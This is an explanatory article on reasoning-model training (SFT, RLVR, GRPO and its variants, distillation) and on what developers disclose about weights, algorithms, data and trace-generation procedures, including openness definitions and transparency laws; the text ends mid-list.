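# How open is reasoning-model training? Published reinforcement learning and undisclosed data generation

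## How reasoning models are trained and which parts can be published

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose trained parameters anyone could download, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the approach. Developers train these models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training favours the attempts that score well, and on a large stock of example solutions, most of which other models wrote. Research papers often describe the reinforcement learning in full, including the equations and settings. They tend to give much less detail about how the example solutions were produced, which limits what people outside the companies can check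 or repeat.

### From a base model to a reasoning model

In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his online textbook on training language models, Nathan Lambert uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. A problem like this takes a different form at each stage of a model's training.

A developer first trains a base model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), on an enormous general collection of text. The base model underneath DeepSeek-R1 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model. Given the primes question, a base model continues the text in some plausible way. It may produce the answer, or it may produce a second quiz question, since on many web pages one exercise follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training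 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. All the training that comes after the base model is called post-training, and a reasoning model acquires most of what sets it apart during this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. An example for the primes question would list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, add them one at a time, and finish with 77. These written-out steps are the reasoning trace. For every token in the response, the training software computes the probability p that the model assigns to it, given the question and the earlier tokens. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of −log p over the whole response, which makes the response more likely. Real traces are long. The mathematics examples that DeepSeek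 used for SFT averaged about 6,100 tokens. In one that *DeepSeek-R1* prints in full, the model reaches a formula, writes that it "seems too simplified", and rechecks the derivation before continuing.

People wrote these examples in 2022, but today a model usually does, which makes them synthetic data. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert defines the term broadly as any training data that another AI model generated in some part. One reason for the switch is cost. Lambert estimates that a human judgement about which of two responses is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. To get a trace for the primes question, a developer picks a teacher model, writes an instruction for it, samples perhaps eight solutions, and discards those that do not end in 77. The developer may also discard solutions that ramble or switch language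 halfway. These choices affect what the student model imitates, but someone who has only the surviving trace cannot see the seven solutions that were discarded.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example response. The developer supplies the question and a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The model being trained then makes several complete attempts, called rollouts; DeepSeek used 16 per question. For the primes question, the verifier can be a few lines of code that extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The algorithm makes the tokens of the better-scoring rollouts more probable and the tokens of the others less probable, then the cycle repeats. For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against test cases. These verifiers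 check only the result, not the steps, so a rollout with two arithmetic errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no errors.

DeepSeek ran this simple loop directly on a base model, with no SFT beforehand, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME (an American school mathematics contest) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The loop needs suitable questions, though. In DeepSeek's algorithm, a rollout's reward counts only relative to the average of its group, so a question contributes nothing to learning if all 16 rollouts get it right or all 16 get it wrong. A current model would learn nothing from the primes question. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves some of the time and that a program can mark. DeepSeek assembled 26,000 in mathematics alone, leaving out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

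Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or on its probabilities. In everyday use, the word means training on outputs, as when the teacher writes solutions to the primes question and the student learns from them by SFT. In the older technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. After "58 + 19 =", a teacher might put 97% on "77" and divide the rest among wrong sums, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities instead of only the single token in the text. This gives the student more information at each position, but it requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models must split text into tokens in the same way, which Lambert gives as part of the reason the method thrives within one developer's own family of models.

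DeepSeek also compared the two routes on a smaller model. It trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and distilled DeepSeek-R1 into a Qwen model of the same size. The distilled model did significantly better on every benchmark. This suggests that for someone with a small model and a modest budget, good traces can be more useful than the algorithm. But this is a single comparison, and the traces came from a teacher about twenty times larger that itself needed reinforcement learning.

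### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

A recipe is the ordered list of training stages together with their data, settings and selection rules. The InstructGPT recipe of Ouyang and colleagues had three stages: SFT on demonstrations written by human contractors, training a second network (the reward model) on human rankings to predict which response people would prefer, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. The three datasets held about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues used SFT, then preference training directly on pairs of better and worse responses, then RLVR, a name they coined. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Recipes changed again in 2026. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training separate specialist models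 for different domains and then merging them into one by distillation. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists this way for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes merging four into a small model for users' own devices. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers list several 2026 models with other designs, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which combines three specialists by SFT on their traces.

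Each step in this history added to what has to be documented about a model. InstructGPT had three datasets, and people wrote or ranked the responses in two of them. A 2026 model may rest on ten or more intermediate models, each with its own SFT data, tasks and verifiers, and an outsider who wants to study the merging step would need those intermediate models too. Lambert says in the interview that he would like the chipmaker NVIDIA to release some of its specialists for this purpose. Post-training has also become the larger part of the work. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, with the later quarters projected, the share for training base models falls from 67%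 to 7%, and the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.

### Eight things a developer can release or withhold

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for a process with this many parts. A developer decides separately about each of the following.

1. **Weights**, the trained parameters. With these an outsider can run the model, test it, train it further and collect its reasoning traces.
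2. **The algorithm and its settings**, such as the update rule, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per question. An outsider can apply the same method to other models and other data.
3. **Training code.** This lets an outsider run the method without guessing at details that the equations leave out.
4. **Prompts or tasks.** An outsider can train another model on the same questions, and can check whether any of them also appear in the tests used to report results.
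5. **Reasoning traces.** These allow an outsider to train a model by SFT straight away, with no teacher to run, and to read what the original model imitated.
6. **The procedure that made the traces**: the teacher, the instructions it received, the sampling settings and the filters. An outsider can make new traces of the same kind for another subject, or change one choice and see what difference it makes.
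7. **Verifiers and task environments.** (A task environment is a repeatable setting with a goal, tools and a grader, in which a model can act and be scored.) With these an outsider can rerun the reinforcement learning under the same rewards, and look for bad answers that the check lets through.
8. **The record of failed runs.** This saves an outsider from repeating dead ends and gives some idea of how many attempts came before the one that worked.

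Tülu 3 is a nearly complete public release of a post-training process. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues released the weights after every stage, the training and evaluation code, the SFT data, the preference data and the prompts for RLVR. They also described methods that did not reliably help. They did this because they considered post-training data and recipes "the most important pieces of the puzzle and the portion with the least transparency". They noted that, in November 2024, no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released that model's post-training data.

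DeepSeek-R1 is a more typical case, though still a fairly open one. DeepSeek released the weights of the main model, of the version trained without SFT, and of six smaller distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1* gives training settings specific enough to copy, including a learning rate of 0.000003, 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout that doubles after step 8,200, and a total of 10,400 steps. It also describes two approaches that failed, which were scoring the intermediate steps of a solution and searching through a tree of partial solutions. The code released with the weights runs the finished model but does not train one. The paper has tables of how many questions and examples each subject contributed, several of the instructions given to teacher models, and a few sample traces from the roughly 800,000 SFT examples. Near the end, it announces the public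 release of the SFT and reinforcement-learning data but gives "xxx" in place of the address.

The same imbalance appears across the field. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. By his classification, 24 came with open weights and 10 with open data, though two of those 10 released most of their data rather than all of it. If anything, the list overstates the field's openness, because it includes only projects that published a technical report. It contains no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, three of the main frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models of their time). Newer reports have not closed the gap. *DeepSeek-V4* names the reinforcement-learning algorithm in its overview of post-training and gives the equation for merging the specialists in a later section, but the overview describes the SFT data for those specialists as "high-quality,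 domain-specific data".

Outsiders can reproduce training code more easily than training data. Even when a developer keeps its code private, other people can write their own from the published equations, and they often release working versions. Open implementations of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, were common enough by 2025 for DeepSeek to compare its own algorithm against the default setting that most of them shared. A private set of 800,000 examples can't be rebuilt this way, because nobody can recover the examples from a table of subject totals.

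Developers often publish the algorithm, its settings and usable code, but seldom the tasks, the traces, the procedure that produced the traces or the verifiers. The open questions are why they make this choice, how much an outsider can still reproduce without those four, and whether anyone can then tell which ingredient made a model good.

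## What "open" means for a reasoning model

In October 2026 the American startup Reflection AI released its first model, Beam. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) called it open-source. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Anyone can download the weights of the 501.3-billion-parameter model and use them commercially. But Turing Post (2026) notes that Reflection did not release its complete pretraining data or its training pipeline. Laskin had told TechCrunch a year earlier that Reflection would publish weights while largely keeping its datasets and full training pipelines proprietary.

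The word "recipe" can also be misleading. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, explains that these recipes are code templates customers can use to fine-tune the finished model for their own work. They do not record how Reflection trained Beam itself.

Reflection has disclosed a good deal about its reinforcement learning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main run produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips, with 110,000 rollouts in progress at once. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, also described a problem with the reward. The company penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens, but a naive version of that penalty teaches a model to give up, because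 failing takes fewer tokens than solving the task. Antonoglou's remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which the model learned to be both correct and brief. Another company could learn from this account, but could not repeat the run without the tasks used to produce the rollouts.

### Five different claims

A developer who calls a reasoning model open may be making any of five claims.

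The most common meaning of "open" is open weights, which anyone can download, but the licence determines how much they can do with the weights. Beam uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes few conditions. Meta released a larger model, Muse Spark Open, under its own licence one day before Beam's weights came out. Products built on Meta's model must display "Built with Muse Spark Open", as Marshall reports, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service. A mid-sized hosting company could sell access to Beam without such an agreement.

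A published method describes the algorithm, settings and training stages, but even a very good one can leave out the data. Brandizzi, in *Poolside's Model Factory*, had long complained about technical reports that cover the training data in one line, with a token count and the words "high-quality". Brandizzi praises the report on XS.2, a coding model from the company Poolside, for spending pages on how the company built it. Poolside also released the weights. The report lacks detail only on the data, and Brandizzi does not blame the company for that. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of publicly available and licensed text written by people. This gives the scale and broad sources, but not enough information to assemble the same dataset. OpenAI publishes much less. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking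 Models*, a newsletter article, lists GPT-5.6's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, although OpenAI did state that it used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning traces that led to successful output.

Open data means that the training examples are public, whether the questions for reinforcement learning, the traces for SFT, or both. The 2025 project Open-Reasoner-Zero released its training code, weights and reinforcement-learning data, which it expanded to 129,000 problems at the end of March that year. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, describes the project as fully open.

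A data-generation procedure is open if it is public how the developer made the examples, from the choice of teacher to the filters. In principle, a developer could publish the procedure but withhold the examples, for instance because it has no right to redistribute the questions.

The fifth claim is that a result is reproducible, meaning that someone else who follows the same procedure gets substantially the same result. A developer can't establish this just by uploading files, because other people have to rerun the work and get that result.

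People use "fully open" for different combinations of released materials. *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the phrase to base models whose training data, code and weights are all public, including Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus. Ai2 also has a more demanding goal of releasing the "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create or modify the model. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi calls *K2-V2* (2025), a model it built from scratch, "360-open". The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* comes with what the model's developers call the complete training recipe, but the recipe covers only the training they added to GLM-4.5-Air, another laboratory's base model.

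### Openness as a property of a graph

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition precise enough to settle some of these cases. The group, based at the University of Waterloo, wants to build fully open models for search. Its first result is a reranker, which scores each document's relevance to a query so that a search system can put the best ones first. A reranker is much simpler than a reasoning model, but the definition applies to both.

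They represent training as a directed hypergraph G = (V, E). The vertices V are artifacts, such as a collection of text, a dataset or a set of weights. Each hyperedge in E is a computation, written as an ordered pair (T, H), where T is the set of artifacts that go in and H is the set that comes out. An edge in an ordinary graph joins one point to one other point. A hyperedge can have several inputs, which is necessary here because fine-tuning needs both a model and a dataset:

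{base model, SFT dataset} → {fine-tuned model}

Running the computation is called "traversing" the edge. Vertices and edges have notes, such as a dataset's address, the exact code version, or the expected number of GPU hours.

A model is fully open and sovereign, under this definition, if everything upstream of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. That includes every artifact and every computation. For a reasoning model, the SFT dataset in the example above has an edge of its own leading into it:

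{questions, teacher model, instructions, filters} → {SFT dataset}

A model fails the test if its developer releases the dataset but not this second edge. An open-weight model also fails if its pretraining corpus and recipe are unavailable, and so does any model fine-tuned from it. INTELLECT-3 would therefore not qualify, however thoroughly its developers documented their own work, because it was fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, whose pretraining data is not public.

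Nobody can follow a web corpus back to each person who wrote a page, so the tracing has to stop somewhere. Lin and colleagues stop at datasets that researchers commonly accept, such as ClimbMix, a pretraining corpus, and MS MARCO, a set of search queries that Microsoft annotated. This seems reasonable for web text but less so for synthetic data. If wide use is enough, a popular collection of reasoning traces could count as a legitimate starting point even though no outsider knows what instructions or filters produced it.

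### Open without being reproduced, and the reverse

Lin and colleagues argue that openness and reproducibility are independent. In one of their examples, an organisation shares its data and code with another under a non-disclosure agreement, and the second organisation reruns the training and gets the same result. The result is reproducible, but the work is not open, because nobody else can see the data or the code.

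The other example comes from Lin and colleagues' own experiments. One set started from a model checkpoint shared by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had stated which dataset and public code produced it. Lin and colleagues did not rerun that code, and they say they trusted that it works as Karpathy describes. The dataset and code were available to anyone who wanted to check.

They also do not expect a rerun to give identical weights. Differences in hardware and software, and operations whose results vary between runs, will change the weights even with the same data, code and random seed. Their standard is that a rerun should support the original claims, for example by scoring about as well on the same benchmarks. They admit that this leaves room for judgement about what counts as close enough.

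Computing power is a separate obstacle. In December 2025 Ai2 extended the reinforcement-learning run of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Beam's four-week run on 10,500 GPUs took about 7 million, more than 60 times as many, before allowing for differences between the chips. If Reflection published every task and verifier, very few universities could repeat the run, though they could still inspect the tasks or try them on a smaller model. Lin and colleagues use "sovereignty" to mean the control an organisation has over a model's development when it does not depend on outside suppliers. A frontier lab can have sovereignty without any openness, and a university may lack it even with a fully open release if it does not have the computers to rebuild the model.

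### What standards and laws ask about data

With open-source software, users get the source code. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open source for software, released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to provide "data information" instead of the training data itself. This is a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

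While OSI was still drafting its definition, juliaferraioli objected in a post on its online forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, that the data has to be included. Others in the discussion gave further reasons. One doubted that anybody could build an equivalent system from a description, and suggested that some organisation try it. Another pointed out that researchers can audit only the datasets they can get, and that such audits had already found test questions from well-known benchmarks in public training data. A third asked what use "data information" would be if it could refer to data that nobody outside the company will ever see.

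A participant posting as stefano replied for OSI. He argued that nobody retrains a fully documented model just to confirm that it can be done, since retraining costs a lot and does not yield an identical system anyway. People fine-tune existing models or train new ones that are meant to be better. He also cited Pythia, a thoroughly documented model trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's hosts stopped distributing it after a copyright complaint. If the definition required available data, Pythia would then have stopped being open source through no act of its developers. juliaferraioli answered that the ability to rebuild a model matters even if nobody is using that ability now, and that a rebuilt model only needs to give statistically similar results.

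Both sides were thinking mainly of web text, and the argument changes somewhat for reasoning traces. A description of a web crawl is a poor substitute for the crawl, because pages change and disappear. But an outsider could use a complete description of a synthetic dataset, including the teacher model, the instructions and the filters, to make a new dataset of the same kind. So "data information" could be more useful for a reasoning model's SFT data than for its pretraining data, if developers supplied it at that level of detail. The copyright problem may also be smaller where a developer's own model wrote the traces, although the questions can still come from copyrighted books and examinations.

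The Model Openness Framework, a separate scheme, sorts releases into classes, with Class I the most open. One participant in the forum discussion placed OSI's draft about midway between Class II and Class I because its training-data requirements were looser than Class I's. He wrote that Class I was closer to what he would expect "open source" to mean. OSI's representative rejected grades of openness on principle because companies would use them to market partly open models as open source. He held that a system either passes or fails. That rule is sensible for a label with legal consequences, such as the EU AI Act's exemption of open-source AI from some obligations, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to know which parts of a model are available.

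Laws in California and the EU require developers to summarize their training data, but not to release it. California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the law's twelve categories, which cover, among other things, the types of data, how the developer acquired them, whether they include copyrighted or private material, any cleaning or filtering, and whether any of the data are synthetic. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

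The first disclosures under these laws have been vague. OpenAI's statement for California lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. For a reasoning model, "synthetic data" could mean a few thousand rephrased web pages or several million traces from a dozen teachers, and the statement does not distinguish between them. xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. Companies that disclose nothing can also expect little embarrassment, because their rivals disclose little too. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, found in December 2025 that the composition of training data was among the most opaque subjects it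 covers, particularly how developers acquire the data and what its characteristics are.

Orr argues that more detailed summaries would not solve the problem. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why, and people build datasets through many improvised decisions that the documentation later presents as an orderly process. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run one, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or choose which to collect. Research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Similarly, a summary of a reasoning dataset might report a million mathematics traces but omit that the developer changed the filter halfway through because the model had begun to ramble.

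Still, there is a good case for summaries. They are meant to let copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers check whether a developer has respected their interests, and to help customers choose between systems. Requiring them also gets some disclosure from companies that would otherwise publish almost nothing. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5.6's training data and methods, but it had to publish a statement under the California law. Outsiders can't reproduce anything from that statement, but a regulator or a court can compare it with evidence that turns up later.

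### Five releases compared

The table shows which of the eight items from the previous section each of five releases includes, according to their developers and press reports.

| | GPT-5.6 | Beam | DeepSeek-R1 | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm and settings | No | Described, with figures | Yes | Yes, as recipes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Fine-tuning templates only | No | Yes | Yes |
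| Prompts or tasks | No | No | Totals and samples | Yes, some on request | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | No | No | A few samples | Yes, some on request | Yes |
| Procedure that made the traces | No | No | Some instructions | Teachers and filters for many datasets | Promised in general terms |
| Verifiers and environments | No | No | Described only | Yes, for Nemotron 3 Super | Promised in general terms |
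| Failed runs | No | Some lessons promised | Two failed approaches | Not promised | Not promised |

Ai2's definition of the model flow covers the procedure and the verifiers because the finished model depends on both. It does not cover failed runs, which are not needed to rebuild that model.

NVIDIA's Nemotron family is harder to classify because the company words its promises differently from model to model. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the family, NVIDIA promises to release weights, training software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". For the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, it says it has released "major portions" of the pretraining corpus. For Nemotron 3 Super, it has also released the reinforcement-learning environments and datasets, which few other companies do. NVIDIA (2026) makes its broadest commitment on data in the model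 card (a standard information page) for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, where it says it is releasing the final pretraining and post-training data. Anyone can download a sample of the code, mathematics and multilingual data, but access to the rest requires NVIDIA's approval.

The Lightning card also provides an example of partial disclosure about data generation. NVIDIA lists more than a hundred synthetic datasets, usually with the source material and the model that generated the data. One entry describes 820,772 mathematical proofs that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wrote for an existing set of problems and that a validation step then filtered. The entry does not include the instructions the model received or the number of attempts per problem. NVIDIA lists the model as "Undisclosed" for many other datasets, including some it bought from the data companies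 Mercor and Turing.

Elsewhere on the card, NVIDIA explains some of its filtering decisions. The company noticed that some teacher models produced traces that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, so it removed those traces with keyword filters. It also removed traces that repeated the same phrases, because it had found that repetition was a strong sign of bad reasoning. Orr finds that legal disclosures leave out practices like these and the reasons for them.

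### When the teacher is proprietary

Some of the Lightning datasets raise a problem that none of the definitions handles well. A developer can publish a dataset with all the prompts and code that made it, but the code may send requests to a proprietary model. It is unclear whether a model trained on that dataset is fully open.

Lin and colleagues ask almost exactly this question and decline to give a general answer, saying it will probably depend on the organisation and the context. They suspect it matters whether the developer used the proprietary model once to produce a saved dataset or needs continued access to it during training.

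NVIDIA lists GPT-5.5 as the generator of one of its mathematics datasets. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5, anyone who already had the dataset could still train on it. But if a developer uses GPT-5.5 as the verifier in reinforcement learning, every new training run produces new rollouts that only GPT-5.5 can score in the same way, so nobody can repeat the training without access to it.

This settles whether an outsider can retrain the model, but not whether they can remake the data. Someone who wants the same kind of dataset for chemistry, or who suspects that one of the prompts was badly worded, still needs GPT-5.5. The data is open and anyone can read the procedure, but running it depends on OpenAI. The dependence can also be partial. To build a set of about 1.2 million examples of chip-design code, NVIDIA used two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and then filtered the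 results with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. An outsider could rerun the writing stage indefinitely, but repeating the filtering would require access to Claude 4 Sonnet.

Open-weight teachers solve the access problem, since anyone can keep a copy, but they do not meet the strict definition. DeepSeek has not released R1's training data, so every model trained on R1's traces depends on undisclosed data. Under the strict definition, none of these models is open, even if its developer has published every prompt, trace and filter. Lin and colleagues recognise that a teacher may not be fully open, but they avoid the issue for now because their reranker needs no synthetic data or teacher. Developers of small reasoning models would find it much harder to do without a teacher, because distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison. It seems more useful to call a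 distilled model with published prompts, traces and filters open from the traces onwards, and to name its teacher, than to put it in the same category as Beam.

Access to a proprietary model can also end without warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government directive restricted access by foreign nationals. The government later lifted the restrictions, but during the suspension a researcher could not have run a data pipeline that relied on either model, even if all of its prompts and code were public.

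## What published reinforcement-learning research discloses

Reinforcement learning is the best-documented part of a reasoning model's training. Much of the published work builds on one algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, almost a year before the company used it for DeepSeek-R1.

### How GRPO works

PPO, the older algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains a second network, the value model, alongside the language model. The value model estimates how well a partly written response will score, and PPO uses that estimate as a baseline for judging the response. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes up a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO has no value model and instead uses the average score of the language model's attempts at the same question as the baseline.

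For each question, the software samples a group of G responses and gives each one a reward r. It then computes the advantage of each response, which is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens in any bad steps of a response that ended with the right answer.

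The software then adjusts the model's parameters to increase this objective, averaged over all the questions in the batch:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − β·KL

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model assigns to token t of that response, divided by the probability the token had when the response was generated. Raising ρ for a token with a positive advantage increases J, and so does lowering it for a token with a negative advantage.

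The clip function limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. If ε is 0.2 and a token in one of the two correct responses had a probability of 0.10, the objective improves as the probability rises to 0.12, but not beyond that. For a token with the same starting probability in a wrong response, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08. The model then writes new responses and the process starts again.

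The last term, KL, measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why later work on reasoning often drops the penalty. Drift is a risk with a learned reward model, which is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. That risk doesn't arise when a program compares the answer with 77, because the comparison stays accurate however much the model changes.

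*DeepSeekMath* gives the pseudocode and main settings for GRPO: 64 responses per question, about 144,000 questions, a learning rate of 0.000001 and a β of 0.04. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a question when its attempts are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, leaving at most a KL penalty to update the model. How often this happens depends on the model's success rate. If it solves a question 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, a group of eight will be all wrong about 92% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53% of the time. If it solves the question half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will be all right or all wrong.

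### Repairs to the algorithm

In early 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model, with plain GRPO. It scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own reinforcement learning on the same model. Other groups had run into similar trouble, so the researchers suspected that DeepSeek's report had omitted critical details (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DAPO*). Their improved algorithm, also called DAPO, makes four changes to GRPO.

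Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of training. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has no effective upper limit. Common choices therefore come to dominate, and the model's attempts at a question soon become nearly identical. To counter this, DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

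DAPO also uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups of responses that are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. It averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, whereas GRPO averages within each response first. Finally, because a response that hits the length limit may contain good reasoning, Yu and colleagues first excluded such responses from the update, then introduced a penalty that grows gradually as a response nears the limit.

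They added the changes one after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + excluding cut-off responses | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

The scores are from March 2025 and are now useful mainly for comparing the methods with each other. Dynamic sampling accounts for 8 of the 20 points, the largest share, although it only changes which questions the model learns from. These shares are rough, because adding the methods in a different order might have produced different gains, and the table has only one result per method. Yu and colleagues averaged each score over 32 passes through the test, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs.

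*DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale* was released with its training code and a dataset of 17,000 mathematics problems. A language model rewrote problems so that each had a whole number as its answer, which made the answers easy to check. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new version gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The paper describes the four steps the model had to follow and prints an example, so it discloses part of a data-generation procedure as well as an algorithm.

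Liu and colleagues found that two of the divisions in GRPO distort training. Dividing by the length of a response spreads its advantage over its tokens. In the example above, the penalty per token is 0.00058 for a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, but only a quarter of that for one of 4,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The division doubles the differences between rewards and their mean when four of eight responses are correct, but triples them when only one is correct.

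Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may also explain some of the steady increase in the length of responses from DeepSeek's model, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. They also found words such as "wait" and "aha" in responses from DeepSeek's base model, before any reinforcement learning.

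### Ceilings and efficiency

Comparing methods at a single point in training can be misleading, because the one that leads early may level off sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this. They fit a curve to each training run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts at held-out problems that the model gets right after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For the standard run of ScaleRL, the paper's recommended recipe, A is 0.61, B is 1.92 and C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours. With these values, the model reaches 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

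The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to its first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and results from the second half followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually answer everything correctly.

Khatri and colleagues tested individual choices in two ways and got different results. They first added each change to a baseline similar to GRPO. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing DAPO's objective with the newer CISPO or GSPO also raised it considerably. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other, about as close as those of three identical runs. Going back to DAPO's objective mainly made training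 less efficient, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77.

So a change that looks essential in one recipe may make little difference to the ceiling in another. Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping the more precise calculation, because it helped when they trained a larger model. Three other changes did raise the ceiling of the finished recipe:

- Using a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, raised it from 0.61 to 0.71.
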